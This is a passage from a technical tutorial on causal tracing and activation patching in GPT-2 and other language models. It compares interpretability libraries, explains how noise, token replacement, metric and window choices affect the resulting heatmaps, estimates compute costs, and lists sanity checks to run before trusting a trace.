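Row 0 is the clean run and row 1 is the restored run. The assignment to `h[1, 3]` changes the model's tensor in place. A line such as `h = h + 1` would only create a new tensor under the same name, and the model would keep using the old one.

Code from older tutorials often contains the `output[0]` error because GPT-2 blocks used to return a tuple, but in nnsight 0.8.4 their output is a plain tensor. Suppose a script saves `output[0][:, 3]` in the clean run and writes it back to `output[0][:, 3]` in the restored run. This used to copy all 1,600 components at position 3, but now it copies component 3 at all seven positions. The shapes match, so PyTorch raises no error, but the heatmap will be almost blank. Writing the index in full, as `output[0][:, 3, :]`, exposes the mistake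 because PyTorch then reports too many indices. Attention modules still return a tuple and need `output[0]`, so it helps to print the shape of each output before editing it.

For a model too large for the user's machine, the same code can run on NDIF. The user sets an API key with `CONFIG.set_default_api_key(...)`, loads the model without `dispatch=True` and adds `remote=True` to the trace:

```python
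model = TransformersModel("meta-llama/Llama-3.1-8B")
with model.trace(prompt, remote=True):
    hidden = model.model.layers[-1].output.save()
```

This works only for models that NDIF hosts. Moving the trace to Llama also requires the same model-specific changes as the ROME code does, and noise vectors of the new model's length. *A unified interface for mechanistic interpretability of transformers* (Dumas) presents nnterp, a partial solution built on nnsight that gives modules the same names in every transformer.

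### The three libraries compared

| | pyvene | TransformerLens | nnsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to add noise | Custom intervention class at the input of layer 0 | Function on `embed.hook_out` | Edit to the embedding module's output |
| Name of the site after layer 15 in GPT-2 | Layer `15`, component `block_output` | `blocks.15.hook_out` | `model.transformer.h[15].output` |
| Models covered | PyTorch transformers, recurrent and convolutional networks | More than 9,000 language models from over 50 architecture families, according to TransformerLens | Any PyTorch model, locally; selected large models through NDIF |
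| Causal tracing tutorial | Yes, Arora's notebook | TransformerLens' *Tutorials* lists an activation patching demo, but none with noise | No example on the package page |
| Best suited to | Reproducing the Space Needle heatmaps and sharing an intervention | Tracing many model families with the same site names | Custom experiments and models too large to run locally |

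## Choosing the settings, estimating the cost and checking the result

A trace can run without errors and still mislead, because the type of corruption, the metric and the window size all affect where the heatmap is dark. The usual defaults come from the original ROME experiments, and researchers have since questioned all three.

### How strong the noise should be

Meng and colleagues tried several kinds of noise on GPT-2 XL. When they lowered the noise level from three standard deviations of the token embeddings to one, the average total effect became very small. Restoring a state then has almost nothing to undo, so indirect effects are hard to see. Uniform noise between −3 and +3 standard deviations worked, but the effects were smaller. This is unsurprising because the standard deviation of this noise is only $3/\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.7, times that of the embeddings.

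Noise with the same mean and covariance as the embeddings also gave smaller but usable effects. This noise varies about as much as the one-standard-deviation noise that failed, so the noise's direction or nonzero mean probably matters as well as its size.

Another test also corrupted the token after the subject. The effects weakened somewhat, but the last subject token still stood out, so its prominence doesn't come from being the last corrupted token.

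For a new model, three standard deviations of noise is a reasonable starting point, rather than a fixed number copied from another model. The total effect shows whether the noise is strong enough.

### Noise or token replacement

Token replacement, such as swapping the Eiffel Tower for the Colosseum, doesn't require choosing a noise level. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared token replacement with adding noise on facts that GPT-2 XL knows. They built a dataset of 145 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair have the same number of tokens but different answers, and each prompt was used once as the clean one and once as the corrupted one. The model gave the correct token an average probability of 49.0%.

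They restored MLP outputs at the last subject token in windows of five layers. With noise, the effect had a clear peak around layer 16. With token replacement, the peak hardly stood out. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times higher with noise. (Both methods also showed large effects in the first three layers, but GPT-2's first MLP strongly affects its output on any task, so those columns say little about facts.)

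Token replacement sometimes gives a sharper result than noise. When GPT-J did addition and subtraction, token replacement produced peaks up to four times as concentrated as noise did. For multiplication, the two methods gave nearly the same result.

The main argument against noise is that the model wasn't trained on such inputs, so its components may stop working normally. Zhang and Nanda found some evidence of this in GPT-2 small, using sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which should continue with "Mary". Certain attention heads (separate units within an attention component) copy the right name to the output. On clean prompts, these heads gave "Mary" an average of 0.58 of their attention.

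Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" made the heads attend to the other name. Adding noise to the second "John" split their attention, with 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the earlier heads that control where these heads attend recovered the whole effect after token replacement, but only about half of it after noise. The noise had evidently disturbed more than the information it was meant to remove.

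Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative and don't claim that results from noise are illusory. They recommend token replacement whenever possible, and noise when no similar subject has the same number of tokens.

Token replacement is limited because it removes only the information that differs between the two subjects. The Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum are both landmarks in European capitals, so a state that leads the model to predict a European capital is similar in both runs, and restoring it changes little. Noise also removes this shared information. Part of the difference in peak height may therefore arise because the two methods measure different things, and the choice of replacement subject can affect the heatmap.

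Switching a trace to token replacement means deleting the noise hook and running the restored passes on the other prompt's tokens. The two token sequences must have the same shape:

```python
assert clean_tokens.shape == corrupt_tokens.shape
```

If a study's conclusion depends on the early site, it makes sense to run both methods on a sample of the facts and report both sets of results.

### Probability or logit difference

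A model's raw score for a token is its logit. The logit difference compares the answer $r$ with a rival $r'$, such as Paris with Rome:

$$\text{LD} = \text{logit}(r) - \text{logit}(r')$$

Researchers usually rescale the effect of a restoration so that 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{restored}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

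The logit difference is also the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, so Arora's printed results are enough to calculate it for the Space Needle. With " San" as the rival, the clean run gives ln(0.976/0.00136) = 6.58 and the corrupted run gives ln(0.0262/0.0319) = −0.20. A restored run with a logit difference of 3.19 would be halfway between them and score 0.5.

The choice of metric can change which token looks most important. For MLP outputs in windows of five layers, Zhang and Nanda added up the effects over all layers and divided the total for the last subject token by the total for the middle subject tokens:

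| Corruption | Ratio using probability | Ratio using logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Token replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With noise corruption and logit difference as the metric, restoring the middle subject tokens has a larger effect than restoring the last one. This weakens the claim that recall is concentrated at the last subject token, since the original heatmaps used noise and probability. The two metrics likely differ because probability understates small recoveries. If a restoration raises the answer's log-odds by 1 from the corrupted Space Needle run, the probability rises only from 0.026 to about 0.07. The same increase in log-odds around a probability of 0.5 adds about 0.24.

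Probability also can't fall below zero, so it may hide components that work against the answer. In the corrupted Space Needle run, a restoration can lower the probability by at most 0.026, which would be invisible on a scale that runs to 0.95. In the sentences about John and Mary, Zhang and Nanda missed a head known to suppress the right name when they used probability with token replacement, but found it with logit difference.

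Logit difference is generally the recommended metric. It cancels out the effect of components that raise every candidate answer equally, such as a head that favors all city names. However, it requires a rival answer to compare with the correct one. Token replacement supplies a rival, the answer for the replacement subject, but with noise the user has to choose one and keep it fixed for the whole heatmap. KL divergence requires no rival, because it measures how far the whole output distribution is from that of the clean run.

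In the TransformerLens sketch, the change takes one line:

```python
ld = logits[0, -1, answer_id] - logits[0, -1, rival_id]
```

The pyvene sketch returns the final hidden state instead of logits, so the user first multiplies it by `gpt.wte.weight.t()`.

### One layer or a window

Restoring a window of layers together can have a larger effect than the sum of restoring each layer alone. Zhang and Nanda restored single MLP outputs, added up the effects of neighboring layers and compared the totals with joint restorations of the same layers. With noise as the corruption and probability as the metric, the peak for joint restoration was 1.40 times the peak for the summed effects with windows of three layers, 1.75 times with five and 1.59 times with ten. The single-layer results had only a weak peak, at layer 15.

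There are two plausible reasons why restoring several layers together can have a larger effect than restoring one. Restoring them together keeps corrupted information from re-entering between them, and the layers may jointly perform a step that none of them can do alone. The first is closer to a side effect of the method, while the second would be a real finding about the model. A tall peak in a ten-layer heatmap could come from either.

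Zhang and Nanda therefore suggest starting with single layers and using windows only if the single-layer effects are small. Once the single-layer trace is done, summing its effects over a window needs no more forward passes, so a user can plot the sum beside the effect of restoring those layers together.

Even a robust peak is a poor guide to where to edit. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (code in a Google repository) traced facts and then edited them at different layers. It found that the tracing effect at a layer was almost no help in predicting how well an edit there would work. Someone who wants to change a fact should therefore test edits at several layers.

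### How many passes a trace needs

With one site per forward pass, the number of restored runs for a fact is

$$\text{passes} = \text{layers} \times \text{positions} \times \text{kinds of component}$$

Tracing the Space Needle prompt on GPT-2 XL takes 48 layers × 7 tokens × 3 heatmaps = 1,008 passes. Each batch contains ten noise samples and a clean row, so the model processes 11,088 sequences.

Arora's pyvene notebook makes 1,008 restored runs with a single noise sample, which should take less than a minute on a 12 GB GPU, according to a comment in the code. The number of passes may be higher, because the code lists the clean prompt as a source once for every restored layer, or 6,706 times in total. If pyvene runs each listing separately, the total is 7,714 passes, which would have to average less than 8 milliseconds each to finish within a minute. That is very fast for a model of this size,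 so the estimate would probably be too low.

Counting calls with a hook on the first layer would settle the question for an installed version. Wu and colleagues show that pyvene also accepts saved values through its `source_representations` argument, so users can compute the clean states once and reuse them.

The speed of each pass depends mostly on the model. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed activation patching in four libraries on a machine with four H100 GPUs, using one batch of 32 prompts like the one about John and Mary. The fourth library, baukit, is a smaller set of tools by Bau. All times are in seconds.

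| | Loading GPT-2 XL | Loading Gemma-7B | Loading Llama-3.1-8B | Patching GPT-2 XL | Patching Gemma-7B | Patching Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| baukit | 3.15 | 6.11 | 4.53 | 0.073 | 0.220 | 0.352 |
| pyvene | 3.14 | 6.26 | 5.74 | 0.074 | 0.222 | 0.348 |
| TransformerLens | 8.99 | 21.56 | 20.63 | 0.205 | 0.208 | 0.332 |
| nnsight | 3.53 | 6.35 | 5.99 | 0.073 | 0.227 | 0.335 |

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe the patching times as comparable, which is true of the two larger models. On GPT-2 XL, however, TransformerLens took almost three times as long as the others. It also loaded all three models more slowly, probably because it converted their weights to a standard format. These timings predate `TransformerBridge`, which skips that conversion by default, so they may not apply to version 3.

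If each pass takes 0.073 seconds, a full Space Needle trace takes about 74 seconds, and tracing 1,000 similar facts takes about 20 hours. At TransformerLens's 0.205 seconds per pass, the 1,000 facts would take 57 hours. These are rough estimates for an H100, and most GPUs will be slower.

### Ways to reduce the cost

Batching saves the most time without changing the result. A different site can be restored in each row of a batch, so with ten noise samples, all seven positions at one layer fit in 71 rows, including one clean row. That is about 500 tokens, close to the size of the benchmark's batches, so the time per pass should be similar. The estimates below assume 0.073 seconds for every pass.

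| Plan | Rows per pass | Passes per fact | Time per fact | Time for 1,000 facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One site per pass | 11 | 1,008 | 74 s | 20 hours |
| Seven positions per pass | 71 | 144 | 11 s | 3 hours |
| Last subject token only, seven layers per pass | 71 | 21 | 1.5 s | 26 minutes |

The last plan leaves out the late site and would miss facts such as the one about Mitsubishi Electric, where an earlier token is decisive. It suits a study that has already traced all positions on a smaller sample.

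**Attribution patching** replaces the restored runs with an estimate from gradients. The program saves the states from a clean run and a corrupted run, then makes one backward pass through the corrupted run to find how sensitive the metric $M$ is to each state. The estimated effect of restoring a state $h$ is

$$\text{IE} \approx (h_{\text{clean}} - h_{\text{corrupted}}) \cdot \frac{\partial M}{\partial h}$$

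with the gradient taken in the corrupted run. One forward and one backward pass per noise sample, plus the clean run, cover every site at once. With ten samples, that is 21 passes for all 1,008 cells. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues include an nnsight example, though its syntax is older than that of version 0.8.4. Gradients must be on, so the line `torch.set_grad_enabled(False)` in the shared setup has to go.

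The estimate assumes that the metric changes linearly with the state, which is a bad assumption for probability. Suppose that a restoration raises the probability of " Seattle" from 0.026 to 0.976. Even if the answer's log-odds changed linearly with the state, the gradient of the probability at 0.026 would predict a rise of only about 0.19, instead of 0.95. Using logit difference as the metric avoids this error.

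Attribution patching estimates the effect of restoring a window of layers by summing the single-layer estimates, so it misses the extra effect of restoring the layers together. It is therefore best for finding candidate sites, which the user can then check with real restored runs.

Running remotely on NDIF helps mainly when a model doesn't fit on the user's hardware. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues found that it saved time for models with at least 3 billion parameters, but only because the user didn't have to load the model. Patching was slower remotely at every size they tested. For a 66-billion-parameter model, patching took 2.74 seconds remotely and 1.89 locally, while loading took 0.4 seconds remotely and 23.7 locally. At those speeds, running remotely becomes slower overall after about 27 passes, and a full trace needs far more. Grouping many traces in one nnsight session sends them as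 a single request, which should remove much of the communication delay.

### Checks before reading the heatmap

These checks take a few passes and catch most of the errors that produce a plausible but wrong heatmap. They should come before the full trace, in this order.

1. **Restore nothing.** The answer's probability must equal the corrupted probability, 0.026 for the Space Needle with Arora's noise. If it is different, a hook from an earlier run is probably still attached, or the two runs used different noise.
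2. **Restore the last layer at the last token.** This must return the clean probability, 0.976. If the result is still 0.026, the restoring hook didn't run or wrote to the wrong place. A value in between suggests that the saved state came from another layer or position.
3. **Restore a position before the subject.** In a prompt that has words before the subject, those words have the same states in the clean and corrupted runs, so restoring them must change nothing. If it does, the noise starts too early or the saved positions are misaligned. Printing the tokens that receive noise also shows whether it ends too late.
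4. **Look at the total effect.** If it is close to zero, the heatmap will be pale or speckled. The noise may be too weak or on the wrong tokens, the model may not know the fact, or the program may be reading the wrong answer token, such as "Seattle" without the space in front.
5. **Change the noise seed.** The main peaks should stay in the same place. If they move, the trace needs more noise samples, and differences between cells that are smaller than the variation between seeds mean nothing.
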